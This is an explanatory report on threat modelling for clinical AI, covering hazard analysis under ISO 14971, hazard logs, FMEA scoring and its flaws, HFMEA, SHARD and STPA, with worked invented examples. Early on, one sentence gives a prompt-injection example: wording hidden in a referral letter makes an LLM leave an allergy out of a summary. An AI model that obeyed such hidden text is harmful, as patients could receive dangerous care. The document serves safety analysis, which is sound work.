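# Threat modelling for AI in healthcare: how clinical AI systems fail and how failures reach patients

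## What is a threat model of a clinical AI system?

Clinical AI is software that uses a model built from past data to predict, classify or write something relevant to a patient's care. A threat model of such a system is a structured account of what could go wrong, by accident or by attack, how it would happen and what would stop it. Ideally, a team builds the threat model before a hospital or clinic starts using the software, and keeps revising it for as long as the software is in use.

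Different kinds of clinical AI enter care at different points. Risk prediction tools run in the background of the electronic record and alert staff when a patient looks likely to deteriorate, such as from sepsis. Image-reading tools mark or sort scans for a radiologist. Large language models (LLMs), which learn from text to generate written replies, suggest diagnoses and treatments while clinicians are deciding what to do. Ambient scribes record the consultation and draft the clinical note, which the clinician edits and signs. Patient chatbots often come in earliest, before any professional knows that the person is unwell.

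All of these except the chatbots are clinician-facing, which means their output goes to a health professional who decides what to do with it. Chatbots are patient-facing, so no professional checks an answer before the patient acts on it. This changes the threat model a good deal.

### Accidents and adversaries

Threat modelling for clinical AI draws on two traditions. One is hazard analysis, which comes from safety engineering in industries such as rail, aviation and chemical processing. It assumes that harm happens by accident, when parts break, people make mistakes or information goes missing. The analyst looks for failure modes, which are specific ways a step or component can go wrong, and works out how each one would affect the people downstream.

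Threat modelling in the narrower sense comes from computer security and assumes an attacker who looks for the weakest point and tries again when the first attempt fails. The analyst starts from the attacker's goal, such as altering or stealing a record, and works out how the attacker could achieve it.

Past error rates can help predict accidental failures, but not deliberate attacks. An AI scribe that accidentally gets one drug name in a hundred wrong will probably do so at about the same rate next month, if nothing else changes. But once an attacker finds wording that, hidden in a referral letter, makes an LLM leave an allergy out of its summary, the trick may work every time they use it.

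*Improving safety claims in digital health interventions* (Harrison, Maple and colleagues, 2024) defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, and security as resistance to intentional, unauthorised acts designed to cause harm or damage to a system. It treats security as one part of the case for safety. This fits ISO 14971 (*Medical devices*, 2019), the international standard manufacturers use to show regulators how they manage risk, which lists data and systems security among the risks it covers. Joining the two also makes clinical sense, because a wrong drug name in a discharge summary endangers the patient whether a transcription error or an intruder put it there, and the same pharmacist might catch it in either case.

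### From hazard to harm

Most of the vocabulary comes from ISO 14971. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as the wrong drug name in a discharge summary. A hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes a patient to the hazard, such as when a nurse has read the summary and is about to give the drug. Harm is injury or damage to a person's health, which in clinical work must include harm from delayed or missed care. (The standard also counts damage to property or the environment.) A control, or safeguard, is a measure that prevents a hazard, catches it or limits its effect. Residual risk is the risk that remains after controls are in place. The standard requires manufacturers to set criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify the level.

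Keeping the hazardous situation apart from the harm makes it possible to estimate risk in two steps. Medical Device HQ's *Medical device software risk management IEC 62304*, a training firm's guide, sets out the usual form:

probability of harm = P1 × P2

P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation arises, and P2 is the probability that it then leads to harm. Software can contribute to P1, but P2 depends on things outside the software, such as what a clinician does with the output. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, often on a grid with one axis for each.

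Haimerl and Reich (2025), in *Risk-based evaluation of machine learning-based classification methods used for medical devices*, apply this to AI that screens for cancer. A false negative, where the software misses a tumour, is a hazardous situation but not yet a harm. Whether harm follows depends on factors such as how fast the tumour grows and whether a later scan finds it in time. Severity matters just as much, because a false alarm may lead to weeks of fear and a biopsy, while a missed tumour can be fatal. A plain accuracy score gives both errors the same weight. When Haimerl and Reich changed the assumed ratio between the two kinds of risk by a factor of ten, the overall risk they calculated rose by as much as 196%.

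P2 also varies from patient to patient. The scoping review *Reported best practices for effective risk management of medical devices* gives the example of a malfunctioning insulin pump, which has different consequences for a newly diagnosed patient with poorly controlled diabetes than for an experienced user whose blood sugar is steady.

In this invented example, a group of hospitals uses an ambient scribe for 10,000 notes a month, and 1% of the drafts name the wrong drug. Clinicians catch 80% of those errors in review, and 5% of the errors they miss harm a patient. The hazardous situation is a signed note in the record that names the wrong drug and that the next prescriber will rely on. The right-hand column shows the same scribe after the catch rate has fallen to 40%.

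| Invented figures, per month | Review catches 80% | Review catches 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Notes | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Drafts with a wrong drug (1%) | 100 | 100 |
| Signed notes with a wrong drug | 20 | 60 |
| P1 | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| P2 | 5% | 5% |
| Patients who come to harm | 1 | 3 |

The scribe is equally accurate in both columns, but harm triples when the catch rate halves because the share of errors that clinicians miss rises from 20% to 60%. Such a fall in the catch rate is plausible. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong, could cause it, and so could fatigue. The fall can even outweigh an improvement in the software. If a new version halves the error rate to 0.5%, but clinicians come to trust it so much that they catch only 40% of the remaining errors, 30 wrong drugs get through and the expected harm is 1.5 patients a month.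 That is more harm than the old scribe caused when clinicians caught 80% of its errors.

Real estimates would be less exact than these figures. BSI's *Medical device software*, guidance written for an earlier edition of ISO 14971, warns that the probability of a software fault is very difficult to estimate because software does not wear out and fail at random. It advises judging most such risks on severity alone. Errors by an AI model are somewhat easier to count. A team can compare 1,000 draft notes with the recordings and count how many name the wrong drug, though the result applies only to those clinics and that version of the software. P2 is the least reliable figure, because hardly anyone tracks what an error does to the patient.

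### The five-stage pathway

Two probabilities are enough for a calculation but too coarse to show where a failure could be stopped. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) divides the route from failure to harm into five stages. With the scribe as the example, the stages are as follows.

1. Upstream vulnerability. Something is already amiss before the software produces any output: poor training data, a badly chosen target for prediction, a software update, a change in the patients, a tampered input. The scribe's developers may have had few recordings of drug names in the local accent.
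2. AI behaviour. The weakness shows up as a misclassification, an omission, false confidence or an unsafe recommendation. The scribe writes the wrong drug.
3. Human and workflow mediation. People accept the output, question it, delay it, ignore it or verify it. The clinician signs the note at the end of a late clinic without reading the medication line.
4. Decision or system effect. Testing, treatment, referral, documentation, discharge or the use of resources changes. The next prescriber renews the wrong drug.
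5. Harm. The patient takes it and is injured, or goes without the right one. Sebin and Karaman Sebin also count unfair access to care, breaches of privacy, and burdens on staff heavy enough to make care worse.

In the invented example, P1 covers the first three stages and P2 the last two. An analyst could instead divide the sequence at the moment a nurse picks up the drug, which would give a smaller P1 and a larger P2 for the same harm. The choice matters little as long as the team makes it the same way for every hazard it compares.

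Real events can branch, repeat or skip stages, or stop halfway through the list. The paper offers the pathway as a way to trace events, with indicators for each stage that a hospital could monitor. It uses literature chosen to illustrate its argument, without a systematic search, and nobody has yet tested the scheme prospectively. This report uses the pathway only to make the analyst describe what happens between the output and the patient, which accuracy figures leave out.

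A wrong output need not harm anyone, because it can be stopped at the middle stages. Sebin and Karaman Sebin report on 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya where clinicians received advice from an LLM. Reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 encounters, or 7.8%. Of those recommendations, 67 appeared in the final documentation and 48, or about 42%, did not. That stopping rate is close to the pessimistic column in the table above, but the comparison is loose because a clinician can ignore advice, whereas a draft note goes into the record unless someone corrects it.

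Even the 67 are not a count of injured patients. A later randomised trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure at 14 days, and the investigators attributed no serious adverse events to the system. But the trial does not rule out harm from bad advice, because treatment failure at two weeks will miss some kinds of damage. Good advice may also have partly offset the bad, since reviewers in the earlier study judged that a risk already present had been fully dealt with in 118 encounters (8.0%).

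A correct output can also do harm. Suppose a skin clinic can see 50 urgent referrals a week, and a new image-reading tool sends it 80, all of which meet the agreed threshold. The queue grows by 30 people each week. After two months, some patients with melanoma are waiting behind others whose lesions will turn out to be benign, even though the tool has made no mistakes. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe two other ways this kind of harm can arise. The interface may encourage people to rely on the output more than they should, or the rollout may assign the checking to clinicians who have neither the time nor the authority to do it. A threat model that lists only wrong outputs will miss all of these.

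### How to word a hazard

Much of this analysis is recorded as short written descriptions, which people tend to write badly. In England, two NHS standards require teams to identify hazards in health software. DCB0129 applies to organisations that build the software, and DCB0160 applies to care organisations that deploy and use it (*UK Core Hazard Log*). *A Structured Methodology for Systematically Describing Health Informatics Hazards* (White, 2019) examined 54 hazard descriptions from logs that organisations had submitted to NHS Digital, which was then responsible for national health IT and employed White as a safety engineer. Twenty descriptions gave a cause, 27 gave an effect on the work, two gave both, and none stated the harm. When White also counted the text under the hazard's name and its clinical impact, two of the 54 mentioned harm to a patient.

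A typical entry concerned the registration of births. It said that the mother had no antenatal record and that staff could not obtain her NHS number. The stated impact was that they could not complete the baby's registration, which sounds like an administrative nuisance. White's rewrite adds the possible harm to the baby, so that a clinician can judge how serious the fault is. If staff cannot register the birth, the baby may miss screening, and a condition such as cystic fibrosis may go undetected while the baby's health deteriorates.

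White's method lists a cause, effect, hazard and harm, in that order. To identify them, the analyst starts at the point where care reaches the patient and works backwards. In one of his examples, software fails to write a patient's allergy to the shared record (cause), so the prescriber does not see it (effect). The patient receives a medicine they are allergic to (hazard) and goes into shock (harm).

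His "hazard" is what ISO 14971 calls a hazardous situation, and the difference confuses people. White's own thesis uses the word both ways. In a survey question, the correct answer for the hazard was a risk calculator that gives the wrong score. In his worked example of a heart-risk calculator, the low score is the effect, and the hazard is the preventive care that the patient never receives. In ISO's terms, the wrong score is the hazard and the missing care is the hazardous situation, so the two examples don't conflict. Only seven people answered the survey, too few to prove anything. All seven picked the right definition of a hazard from a list, but none could correctly sort the four parts of a short accident sequence, so knowing the definition was evidently not enough to apply it.

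### A complete hazard log entry

The hazard log is an up-to-date record of every hazard, with its causes, effects, controls, residual risk and owner. An NHS log has fields for the hazard's number, name and description, its potential clinical impact, possible causes, existing controls, a risk rating and proposed mitigations. The entry below fills in those fields for the invented scribe and adds rows for the residual risk, any new risk that the extra control creates, and the owner.

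| Field | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Number and name | H-014: wrong drug in a note drafted by the scribe |
| Description | The scribe writes a different drug from the one the clinician named, such as hydralazine (for high blood pressure) in place of hydroxyzine (for itching). The clinician signs the note without noticing. The next prescriber relies on the note, and the patient takes the wrong drug. |
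| Potential clinical impact | Low blood pressure and a fall, while the itching goes untreated. Other mix-ups could cause bleeding or dangerously low blood sugar. |
| Possible causes | Similar-sounding names; background noise; a visit that covers several drugs; a software update |
| Existing controls | The clinician reads and signs every note. An audit puts the catch rate at 80%. |
| Initial risk | Likelihood: one patient harmed per 10,000 notes, or one a month. Severity: serious, with possible admission to hospital. Not acceptable without further controls. |
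| Additional controls | Before signature, software compares each drug in the draft with the patient's medication list and highlights any mismatch. In testing it finds half of the errors that review misses. |
| Residual risk | Likelihood: one patient harmed per 20,000 notes, or one every two months. Severity: unchanged. |
| New risk from the control | Clinicians may read less closely because they expect the highlight to appear. |
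| Owner and status | Lead clinician for outpatients; open; review after the next software update |

Safehand's *Review of the DCB 0129/0160 standards part 6* (2025), from a consultancy that works with these logs, reports that organisations interpret "initial clinical risk" and "existing controls" in very different ways. With the invented figures, a team would record five harmed patients a month if it scored the scribe as if nobody read the drafts, but only one if it counted the clinician's review. White treats initial risk as the risk with existing controls in place but before any are added, and the initial risk row in the entry above follows him.

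The severity does not change because, as White notes, it is generally difficult to make the harm from a health IT hazard less severe, and controls mostly make it less likely. The new control may also be less effective than the team predicted in the log. If clinicians relax once the highlights appear, and their own catch rate falls from 80% to 60%, 40 errors get past them, the software finds 20 of those, and one patient a month is harmed, the same as before. The team would only discover this by measuring the catch rate again after the change, and would then need to correct the log entry.

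## How do you list the ways each step can fail?

The log entry for the scribe starts from a failure somebody had already thought of. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a procedure for identifying failures nobody has thought of yet. A team breaks a process into steps, asks how each step could go wrong and works out what would happen to the patient. FMECA also ranks the failures by criticality, though many people call both methods FMEA. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) report in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* that aerospace and car makers used the method before hospitals took it up in the early 1990s. They call it the most prominent technique of its kind in healthcare.

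### The procedure

Suppose a large hospital wants to use an LLM to draft its discharge summaries, the letters it sends to GPs to explain what happened during a patient's stay and what should happen next.

**The team** needs people who do the work at each step: a ward doctor, a nurse, a pharmacist, someone from IT who knows which records the software can read, and a GP, who has to act on the letter. Patients and families can join too. In *Safer Type 1 Diabetes Care at Home*, parents of children with diabetes worked through two FMEAs with clinic staff. Participants rated how often each failure happened and how likely someone was to notice it, and clinicians rated the severity. In *A practical guide to Failure Mode and Effects Analysis in health care*, Ashley, Armitage and Neary (2010) advise planning 10 to 15 hours of meetings for a first FMEA on a narrow topic. For eight people, that is 80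 to 120 hours of staff time.

**Map the process.** For the discharge summary, the map might have five steps.

1. The software collects the notes, test results and drug charts from the stay.
2. The LLM drafts the summary.
3. A ward doctor edits and signs it.
4. The hospital sends it to the GP.
5. The GP updates the patient's medicines and arranges any follow-up.

The map has to show the work as people really do it. If doctors sign summaries in batches at the end of a shift, the words "edits and signs" hide what may be the weakest step.

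**List the failure modes.** For each step, the team writes down what could go wrong, why, and what it would do to the patient.

**Score them.** The team gives each failure a score for severity (S), occurrence (O) and detectability (D). A high detectability score means that the failure is hard to catch. The product is the risk priority number:

RPN = S × O × D

The table uses five-point scales. On the occurrence scale, 1 means a failure happens yearly, 2 monthly, 3 weekly, 4 daily and 5 hourly. This scale comes from Canada's Institute for Safe Medication Practices, and *Application of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to improve medication safety* (Anjalee, Rutter and Samaranayake, 2021) used it in a hospital pharmacy.

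| Step | Failure mode (invented) | Effect | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The software collects the record before the last blood test comes back | The GP continues a drug that is damaging the kidneys | 4 | 3 | 4 | 48 |
| 2 | The draft omits that the ward stopped a blood thinner after a bleed | The GP restarts it and the patient bleeds to death | 5 | 2 | 4 | 40 |
| 2 | The draft mentions a follow-up scan that nobody has booked | The patient waits for an appointment that never comes | 3 | 4 | 3 | 36 |
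| 2 | The draft gives weekly methotrexate, an arthritis drug, as daily | Fatal poisoning, unless the pharmacy's software flags the dose | 5 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 2 | The draft repeats a paragraph | The GP loses a few seconds | 1 | 5 | 2 | 10 |

The team ranks the failures, starts at the top, and gives every action an owner. Here the software could check for new results at signing and mark any test still outstanding. It could copy stopped drugs straight from the drug chart instead of relying on the LLM to mention them. It could also compare every appointment in the draft with the booking system.

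After the change, the team rescores the failure. If the new list of stopped drugs cuts the detectability score for the blood thinner from 4 to 2, the RPN falls from 40 to 20. The new score is only a prediction until someone checks a sample of signed letters against the drug charts.

Occurrence scores need local data as well. *CARE (2026)*, which presents a tool for flagging errors in medical summaries, treats omissions and hallucinations (statements that the source does not support) as the two central failure modes. It cites hallucination rates from 1–2% in controlled note generation to 42% of summaries with at least one unsupported statement. These rates measure different things, so a team's score could vary widely depending on which one it borrows.

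### A trial on real summaries

*Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues, 2026) describes an FMECA for summaries written by an LLM. A panel of eight experts from different disciplines identified 14 failure modes from the literature and brainstorming, and grouped them into categories. They adapted occurrence, severity and detectability into five-point scales. Reviewers then used the framework to annotate 36 discharge summaries for four patients, working independently in two rounds. GPT-OSS 120B, an open LLM, had written the summaries from real clinical data at Geneva University Hospitals.

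Agreement improved between the rounds, reaching "moderate-to-substantial" for identifying failure modes and "good" for scoring severity and detectability. The evaluators were confident using the framework and gave it 79.2 out of 100 on an adapted System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire about how easy a tool is to use.

This is reasonable evidence that people who have practised with the list can apply it in much the same way. It is much weaker evidence of how often the LLM fails. The 36 summaries came from four patients, and summaries drawn from the same record probably share some gaps. If a failure never appeared in 36 independent summaries, its true rate could still be as high as 8% (the upper 95% confidence limit). If all the summaries for a patient succeed or fail together, the sample is effectively four, and the limit rises to 53%. Four patients also cannot represent a hospital's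 full range of allergies, transfers and complicated drug changes, and another model might fail differently.

Agreement between reviewers also does not prove that they found everything. Two careful people can overlook the same omission and still agree perfectly, because a missing sentence leaves nothing on the page to mark.

*Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* describes a study at Ghent University Hospital in which Deschepper asked experts to assess an LLM's summaries. Missing information was the most common error. Agreement between the experts was modest, with a median Cohen's kappa of 0.36 (range 0.07 to 0.56), where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed least about the medication section.

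### Guide words

If a team simply asks what could go wrong, people tend to name the failures they remember. With a guide-word method, the team asks the same short set of questions about every step. The best known is Hazard and Operability Analysis (HAZOP), which chemical engineers developed to examine how flows through a plant could depart from the design. *Embracing Machine Learning in Safety Assurance in Healthcare* (Jia, 2021) uses a software version called SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design), whose guide words are omission, commission, early, late and incorrect value.

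For the information about the stopped blood thinner, the guide words produce the following list.

| Guide word | Possible failure (invented) |
|---|---|
| Omission | The letter does not mention that the ward stopped the drug |
| Commission | The letter says the ward stopped a drug that it in fact continued |
| Early | The hospital sends the letter before the consultant makes the final drug changes |
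| Late | The letter arrives after the GP has renewed the old prescription |
| Incorrect value | The letter gives the wrong date for restarting the drug |

The late letter may have no errors in its text, so a reviewer who checks only the text would pass it. For each deviation, the analyst asks whether it could really happen and whether it would be dangerous. If so, the team looks for a way to make it less likely or less harmful, and often records this as a safety requirement.

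Jia applied SHARD to a model that recommends doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. The analysis covered the patient data, the model's recommendation, the doctor's decision and the nurse's administration of the drug. One hazard was a sharp change in the recommended dose. Jia used the analysis to set safety requirements for the model, modified it, and compared its largest dose changes with those of the original version and of clinicians. Jia could therefore use the analysis to change the model's design, whereas a hospital that analyses a finished product can usually only add checks around it.

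Another of Jia's analyses covered beta-blockers after surgery to remove the gullet. The safety argument focused on omission of the drug, because patients who miss it may develop atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Jia then used hospital records to estimate how strongly missing the drug was linked to atrial fibrillation, which gives a team a better basis for scoring than opinion.

### Open brainstorming

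Capio S:t Göran Hospital in Stockholm took a looser approach before it let AI replace one of the two radiologists who read each screening mammogram. Gerigoorian, Kloub and colleagues (2025), in *Risk inventory and mitigation actions for AI in medical imaging*, ran 30- to 40-minute brainstorming sessions with ten staff, including radiologists, radiographers, managers and a financial controller, and interviewed two outside experts. In the groups, people wrote down their ideas before anyone spoke, to avoid influencing one another. The moderators used eight risk domains as prompts, including patient safety, finance and technology.

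The participants came up with 87 risks. After removing overlaps, refining the wording and checking relevance, the researchers kept 23, for which the hospital's staff and researchers proposed 51 countermeasures. Only four of the 23 fell mainly under patient safety:

- The one remaining radiologist might miss symptoms that the radiographer had noted.
- The hospital might set the AI's threshold too high or too low.
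- Radiologists might rely on the AI too much.
- Nobody knew how well it worked in unusual cases, such as women with breast implants.

To deal with the missed symptoms, the hospital planned for radiographers to set a flag in the imaging system that would send those women's scans to a special list.

Other risks on the list included junior radiologists who never gain enough experience, stress on the remaining reader, and a supplier that raises its prices. An FMEA could easily have missed these because none of them belongs to a particular step. But nobody traced a mammogram through the process step by step, so the list doesn't show which steps went unexamined. No patients took part either. A hospital could hold an open session first, then use guide words, and merge the lists. Even then it might miss harm that arises when every step works as intended, as in the melanoma queue described earlier.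 STPA is meant to find this kind of problem.

### Where the failures cluster

In online adaptive radiotherapy, staff adjust the treatment plan while the patient lies on the couch. They take a new image, check and correct the outlines of the tumour and nearby organs (often drawn by software), and approve a new plan, all within minutes. As in other uses of clinical AI, people have to check a machine's output quickly.

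*Failure modes and effects analysis for clinical implementation of online adaptive radiotherapy* (Balaji, Wegener and colleagues, 2026) combined 11 FMEAs and found 300 failure modes, of which 49.6% ranked as high risk. Most of the high-risk failures arose during the treatment session, especially where staff interacted with the software or outlined the anatomy. The review linked 144 failure modes to human and process factors, 124 to outlining, 35 to data quality and 15 to changes in the patient's anatomy, with some counted under more than one theme. For example, staff might load the wrong patient's plan, overlook a badly drawn automatic outline, or accept a poor plan because time is short.

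Emert, Vallhagen Dahlgren and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in proton therapy. In *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance*, they traced 33 of 44 failure modes to people, procedures, communication or the way staff interacted with the system. For the discharge summary, this suggests looking most closely at step 3, where the doctor edits and signs.

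These figures count failures that experts listed, not accidents. The risk ratings also depend on who gives them. Balaji and colleagues note that centres new to the technique often rated a large share of failures as high risk, while experienced centres tended to rate the same events moderate or low. When half the failures are rated high risk, the ranking does little to narrow the list. A team in Würzburg analysed an AI-driven system before using it, then repeated the analysis a year later with the benefit of experience. A hospital doing its first FMEA on a new AI tool should probably plan to do the same.

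### Do two teams find the same failures?

In 2009, two teams from different hospitals in the same English NHS trust each carried out an FMEA on the use of vancomycin and gentamicin, antibiotics that need careful dosing and blood tests. Shebl and colleagues report that both teams mapped the same main steps, which also matched what a researcher saw on the wards. But of the 50 failures each team identified, only 17 were common to both. The teams' scores also differed so much that they would have tackled different problems first.

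The small overlap suggests that both teams missed a lot. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting how many animals turn up in both. The same calculation here gives 50 × 50 ÷ 17, or about 147 possible failures, of which the two teams together found 83. This estimate is very rough, because it assumes that all failures are equally easy to find and that both teams split them the same way. If some failures are hard for anyone to think of, the true number is higher.

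The trust's incident reports confirm gaps in the teams' lists. Of 22 relevant incidents over three years, 13 were of types the teams had identified. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the type of failure staff reported most often, which neither team had listed. "Omission" is the first guide word in SHARD, so that method would at least have prompted the teams to consider omitted doses.

The teams also rated failures as more severe and more frequent than the staff who reported the incidents did. It is hard to say who was right, because staff do not report every error and they score the harm they saw, while an FMEA team may imagine the worst that could have happened.

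Anjalee and colleagues studied a Sri Lankan hospital pharmacy, where two teams of pharmacists found 48 and 42 failure modes. They report that 69 of these 90 were common to both teams, but their table lists 24 shared failures, ten from one team only and eight from the other. Even so, the overlap was larger than in England, perhaps because everyone worked in the same department and the same researcher led all the meetings.

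The teams still scored the same failures differently. For counting out the wrong quantity of medicine, their RPNs were 40 and 16 on a scale up to 100. For copying the wrong dose or frequency onto a label, they were 36 and 6. So sharing a setting and a facilitator may help teams find the same failures without making them agree on which matter most.

Priorities can also depend on whether a team averages its members' individual scores or agrees on a score through discussion, as Ashley and Armitage (2010) found in *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*.

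### What is wrong with the RPN?

In the discharge summary example, the methotrexate error (5 × 1 × 2) and the repeated paragraph (1 × 5 × 2) both have an RPN of 10, so an error that could kill a patient ranks the same as one that is only a nuisance.

The underlying problem is that the scores are ordinal, so they show which of two ratings is higher but not by how much. A severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. The steps can also be uneven. On the occurrence scale, going from 4 (daily) to 5 (hourly) is a 24-fold increase but raises the RPN by only a quarter, while going from 1 to 2 is a 12-fold increase and doubles the RPN. If the team replaced the five occurrence scores with the number of events per year (1, 12, 52, 365 and 8,760), the repeated paragraph would move from joint last to first.

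Shebl and colleagues describe further problems with the usual ten-point scales. Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur as an RPN, and the second largest is 900. Several values, such as 60, can arise from 24 combinations of scores. Small disagreements about a score can also change the RPN by very different amounts. Scores of 3, 8 and 8 for severity, occurrence and detectability give an RPN of 192, and so do scores of 8, 3 and 8. Raising the severity by one point adds 64 to the first RPN but only 24 to the second.

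One failure should still rank above another, however the team numbers the scales, if it scores at least as high on all three and higher on at least one. The omitted blood thinner (5, 2, 4) ranks above the methotrexate error (5, 1, 2) by this rule, but they are the only pair of the ten in the table that can be ranked from the scores alone. Ranking the other nine depends on how much severity the team would trade for frequency or detectability, and a team that multiplies the scores makes that choice without discussing it.

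Emert and colleagues use RPNs while acknowledging these weaknesses, including poor reproducibility and confusion between occurrence and detectability. They compared scores for a single proton therapy workflow with no patient-specific checks and then with each of three kinds of check. Checks based on the machine's log files lowered the risk score by 40.3%, measurements by 34.7% and an independent dose calculation by 8.5%. Using one baseline removes some of the differences between teams but, as they acknowledge, a 40% lower score does not mean 40% less harm. *A group‐based hands‐on seminar for teaching failure mode and effects analysis* also advises against comparing RPNs from groups that worked separately.

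### Better ways to set priorities

The simplest remedy is to rank by severity first. Both potentially fatal errors in the example then go to the top, and the repeated paragraph drops to the bottom. This resembles BSI's advice to judge most software risks on severity alone, and it avoids guessing at probabilities. But almost any medication error could kill someone in some circumstances, so a team that always imagines the worst case will give half its list a 5 and still lack a useful ranking.

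Healthcare FMEA (HFMEA), which the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) introduced in 2001, replaces the RPN with a matrix and a series of questions. In the VA National Center for Patient Safety's *Healthcare Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (HFMEA)*, the team reads a hazard score from the matrix. Severity and probability each have four levels, and scores run from 1 to 16. Under the center's *HFMEA Decision Tree*, the team first asks whether the score is 8 or higher. If not, it asks whether the step is a single point of weakness, meaning its failure alone would cause an adverse event. A failure that meets neither condition needs no further action. For the rest, the team asks whether an effective control already exists and whether the failure is so obvious that someone would catch it in time. If both answers are no, the team has to act.

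In the example, the team drops the repeated paragraph straight away. The methotrexate error is catastrophic but very rare, so it scores only 4. It stays in if the GP's practice copies doses directly from the letter, because that makes the draft a single point of weakness. The team then has to find out whether the pharmacy's software flags a daily dose. If it does, the team can stop there, provided it records that patients' safety depends on the alert. The tree still depends on judgement, because rating the error one level more probable would raise its score from 4 to 8, which crosses the threshold.

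Teams can also treat the scores mainly as a way to start a discussion. Ashley and Armitage favour agreeing on scores together because it brings out the reasons behind different opinions. Suppose the ward doctor gives the omitted blood thinner a detectability of 2, and the GP gives it a 5. Averaging the scores to 3.5 would hide that both are right. The doctor has the drug chart open while signing and can see that the ward stopped the drug, but the GP has only the letter.

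## How do you find harms that occur when no part has failed?

A team that asks how each step of a process could fail is assuming that harm requires a failure. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in their handbook on systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), describe accidents in which no part failed. In one, a car rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. Customers drove the cars onto ferries and switched off the engines, so the devices disabled the cars when the ferries moved. The ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

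Both the device and the ferry had worked as designed, so an analyst who studied either one alone would have found nothing wrong. Leveson and Thomas argue that analysing parts separately works only if each part behaves the same alone as it does in the whole and the parts don't influence each other through feedback loops. Neither condition holds in a hospital ward. A nurse who gets 30 alerts a shift responds to them differently from one who gets three, and nurses' responses may lead the hospital to change the alert threshold.

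Accidents can also happen because a person or a program is wrong about the current situation. The software on the Mars Polar Lander shut down the descent engines 40 metres above the surface because the unfolding legs had set off the sensors that signal touchdown. Engineers knew the legs could do this, but the software requirements did not mention it. A doctor can make a similar mistake by assuming a patient has received an antibiotic that is still in the pharmacy.

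### Losses and hazards

In STPA, the team starts with the outcomes it wants to prevent and works backwards. Suppose a hospital has a model that uses vital signs and blood results to estimate each inpatient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If the risk crosses a threshold, the software alerts the nurse, who calls the doctor. The doctor prescribes an antibiotic, the pharmacy checks and releases it, and the nurse gives it.

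The team first lists the losses, which are outcomes that patients, staff or the hospital would find unacceptable.

- L1: A patient dies or suffers an injury.
- L2: Staff lose time that other patients need.

It then lists the system-level hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst circumstances.

- H1: A patient with sepsis goes more than an hour after the first signs without an effective antibiotic (L1).
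- H2: A patient receives an antibiotic that is unnecessary or dangerous for them (L1).
- H3: Staff deal with a false alarm while a sicker patient waits (L1, L2).

A hazard in this sense is closer to what ISO 14971 calls a hazardous situation, so a team using both methods should say in its hazard log which meaning it uses.

Leveson and Thomas advise keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards and leaving out the word "unsafe", which only restates the question. They also rule out hazards that name a component or a cause. "The alert fails" would break this rule and steer the team towards the software before anyone had looked at the pharmacy.

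The team turns each hazard around to get a safety constraint. For H1, every patient with sepsis must receive an effective antibiotic within an hour of the first signs. This constraint doesn't mention the alert, so the team can still decide that the best solution is something else.

### Who directs whom

The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what directs whom and what information comes back. In STPA, a "controller" is anyone or anything that gives direction, including software. The table shows the control structure for the invented ward.

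| Controller | Directs | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital sepsis committee | Alert software | Sets the threshold and the rules for silencing alerts | Monthly counts of alerts and missed cases |
| Alert software | Nurse | Sends, repeats or silences an alert | Vital signs, blood results and prescriptions in the record |
| Nurse | Patient's bedside care | Calls the doctor, takes blood, gives drugs | Patient's condition, alerts, drug chart |
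| Doctor | Nurse and pharmacy | Orders tests, starts and stops drugs | Nurse's report, test results, pharmacy queries |
| Pharmacy | Supply of the drug | Releases or holds a prescription | Prescription, recorded allergies, kidney function |

Gaps in the feedback column are often the most useful part of the diagram. In this one, the software receives the doctor's prescription but no record of whether the nurse gave the drug. The committee sees monthly counts of missed cases but not how long each patient waited for treatment.

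Leveson and Thomas describe a problem caused by missing feedback. Pilots kept breaking the pedals in a flight simulator, although the same pedals lasted in the real aircraft. When a real aircraft brakes to a stop, its nose dips slightly. The simulator didn't reproduce the dip, so pilots braked harder and for longer. Adding the dip to the software was a better solution than fitting stronger pedals, because the pedals weren't at fault.

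### Four kinds of unsafe action

The team now takes each control action and asks when it could lead to one of the hazards. STPA has four types of unsafe control action.

| Type | Example (invented) | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The software sends no alert although the patient is deteriorating from an untreated infection | H1 |
| Given wrongly | The doctor prescribes an antibiotic for a patient whose fever is a reaction to another drug | H2 |
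| Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The nurse gives the antibiotic before taking blood for culture, so the laboratory can't identify the bacterium and the doctor can't tell that the drug is the wrong one | H1 |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The software keeps an alert silent for six hours although the patient has not yet had a first dose | H1 |

Some actions have no duration, so the fourth type doesn't apply to them. For example, the doctor's decision to phone a consultant can come too late, but it makes little sense to ask whether the decision lasted too long.

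An unsafe control action need not be a mistake. Silencing an alert, for example, is sensible if the patient has been treated but dangerous if they haven't. A description of an unsafe control action therefore has to include the context, along with the controller, the action, the type and the hazard it could lead to.

### A scenario in which everyone follows the rules

In the last step, the team writes loss scenarios. These explain why a controller might take an unsafe action, or why a safe instruction might not have its intended effect.

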